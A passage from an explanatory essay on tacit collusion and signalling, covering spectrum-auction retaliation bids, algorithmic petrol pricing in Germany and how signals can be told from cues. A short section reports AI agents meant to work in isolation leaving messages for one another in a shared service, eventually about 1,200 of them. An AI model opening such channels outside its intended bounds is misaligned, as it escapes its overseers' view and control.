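A company choosing from a menu can't choose the last digits of its bid, but it can still retaliate. Just before round 117 of the 2006 auction, Cavalier Wireless outbid T-Mobile for a licence in Hawaii on which T-Mobile had held the highest bid for about 60 rounds. In round 117, T-Mobile took that licence back and also bid on one that Cavalier held in Columbia, Missouri, where T-Mobile bid at no other time. Cavalier recovered Columbia in the next round and never bid in Hawaii again. The rules had removed the explicit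 part of the message, but Cavalier could still infer the rest from who was bidding where.

The 2008 auction made this harder by hiding bidders' names until the end. A company that lost a licence could no longer tell which rival had taken it, so it didn't know whom to punish. It also couldn't easily show a rival that a bid elsewhere was a reply.

### Petrol stations with pricing software

Unlike a retaliating bid, a petrol station's price change doesn't have to single out a rival. The German government collects and publishes fuel prices, so each station can follow what its neighbours charge. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied what happened after pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017 (*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, 2024).

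The researchers didn't know which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set prices. They measured how often a station changed its price each day, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly it responded to crude oil costs and local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if the biggest changes in at least two of these four measures came within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, and most of the changes occurred in the summer of 2017.

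Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't. For example, a station in a busy area might be both more likely to buy it and able to charge more. To deal with this, the researchers estimated each station's likelihood of adopting from how common adoption was across its brand, since a head office may help its stations pay for new technology. This works if the brand's decision affects a station's profits only by making the station more likely to adopt.

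*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a shorter account by two of the researchers, reports that adopting the software raised margins by about 15 per cent. Assad and colleagues found an increase only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only when all the stations had adopted the software, and were then almost 40 per cent higher than in markets where none had. The software probably affected competition, because a station with no competitors should also have benefited if the software had only helped each station to predict demand.

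It could do this without anyone signalling. Where all the stations had adopted, a station became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres an hour and make 10 cents a litre. One cuts its price by 2 cents and sells 1,600 litres an hour, which raises its hourly profit from €100 to €128. Once the other matches the cut, each sells 1,000 litres an hour at a margin of 8 cents and makes €80. Suppose this lasts for three hours before both return to the old price.

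| Time before the rival matches the cut | Gain before matching | Loss after matching | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | €168 | €60 | €108 gain |
| 10 minutes | €5 | €60 | €55 loss |

A program that learns from its profits will stop cutting prices when its rival reacts within minutes. Each program's prices depend on the other's, so they form a feedback loop. Whether this loop is also communication depends on why the rival's program matches price cuts. If it matches because this wins back customers the same day, its new price is only a cue. If it has learned to match because this makes the other program less likely to cut its price tomorrow, the new price is a signal, though the rival's program could post exactly the same prices in either case.

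Parallel prices are even weaker evidence. Two stations may both raise their prices at nine in the morning because crude oil has become more expensive. Or they may use the same software, which makes the same calculation from the same data, much as two copies of a language model can choose similar prices without responding to each other. Clark and Ershov also discuss a third possibility, in which a supplier collects data from competing stations and uses it to set all their prices. Information then passes between the competitors through the supplier, not through the prices drivers see.

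A price change whose cause affects only one station would be more informative. If a late delivery forces one station to raise its price and its neighbour follows, the neighbour is probably responding to that increase. Evidence of signalling would have to include behaviour that makes little sense as a way to sell petrol. For example, a station might raise its price for ten minutes at three in the morning, when it has few customers but its rivals' software is still checking prices. Even this could result from a program trying out different prices.

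Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the software companies or petrol brands. They suggest that authorities could test pricing programs in simulated markets. Investigators could then change a competitor's price and see how the program reacts, which they can't do with an ordinary price record. They could also run the program against a competitor that never responds. If the program stopped matching price cuts after learning that matching had no effect on the competitor, its earlier matching was probably a signal.

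### AI agents that left notes

In 2026, some OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation noticed traces of other agents in a service they shared. The traces were cues, because the other agents hadn't left them to inform anyone. Agents then left explicit messages for unknown readers, and the replies made the communication two-way. About 1,200 agents later took part, according to an August 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The agents that took part in July already had a language and had been trained while an earlier message board existed, so their communication didn't emerge from nothing.

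### Intent and the missing comparison

Cramton and Schwartz, who advised the Department of Justice on the spectrum auction, make no claim about what any company intended, and they warn that the apparent signalling may have been coincidental. The Department, however, alleged that Omnipoint believed Lancaster and Salisbury were important to NextWave, and that NextWave would have paid more for Toledo. A list of bids can't confirm these claims, because they concern private information. Company documents or testimony might have confirmed them, but the case ended before a court heard any. Lee and colleagues had a similar problem at the crossings, because they questioned pedestrians but not the drivers who had slowed for them.

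It is also difficult to establish what would have happened without a signal. Cramton and Schwartz used prices in markets without apparent signalling to predict what companies would otherwise have paid for the licences they won by signalling. The actual prices were not appreciably lower than predicted, but signalling may still have had an effect.

One reason is that companies signal where they face strong competition. Suppose a licence in a quiet market sells for $600,000, while one that two companies want would sell for $1 million if they kept bidding. If a signal ends the contest at $700,000, it saves the winner $300,000, but a comparison with the quiet market would suggest that signalling had raised the price by $100,000. The researchers allowed for some differences between markets, including how many companies bid early on, but they may not have accounted for how much particular companies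 wanted a licence.

A threat can also lower prices in places where nobody carries it out. If a company has retaliated in one market, rivals may avoid its other markets from the start, and those markets will appear to have had no signalling. Cramton and Schwartz therefore compared companies as well as licences. Only six of the 153 registered bidders signalled regularly, and they won about 40 per cent of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. On the two blocks of licences open to companies of all sizes, these six paid $2.50 per person covered, compared with $4.34 for the others. They still paid significantly less when the researchers allowed for differences between markets. But the six may also have been more patient or skilful than the others, and this comparison can't separate those qualities from the effect of signalling.

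The FCC's rule changes come closer to removing the signal itself. Bajari and Yeo compared four auctions held between 1995 and 2008 and concluded that the new rules probably limited collusion. However, the licences and the mobile phone industry had also changed, and Bajari and Yeo describe their evidence as limited. A regulator selling many similar licences could choose at random which sales would hide the bidders' names, then compare the prices. Similarly, a car maker could randomly vary how early its cars begin to slow at the same crossing and record when pedestrians step out.
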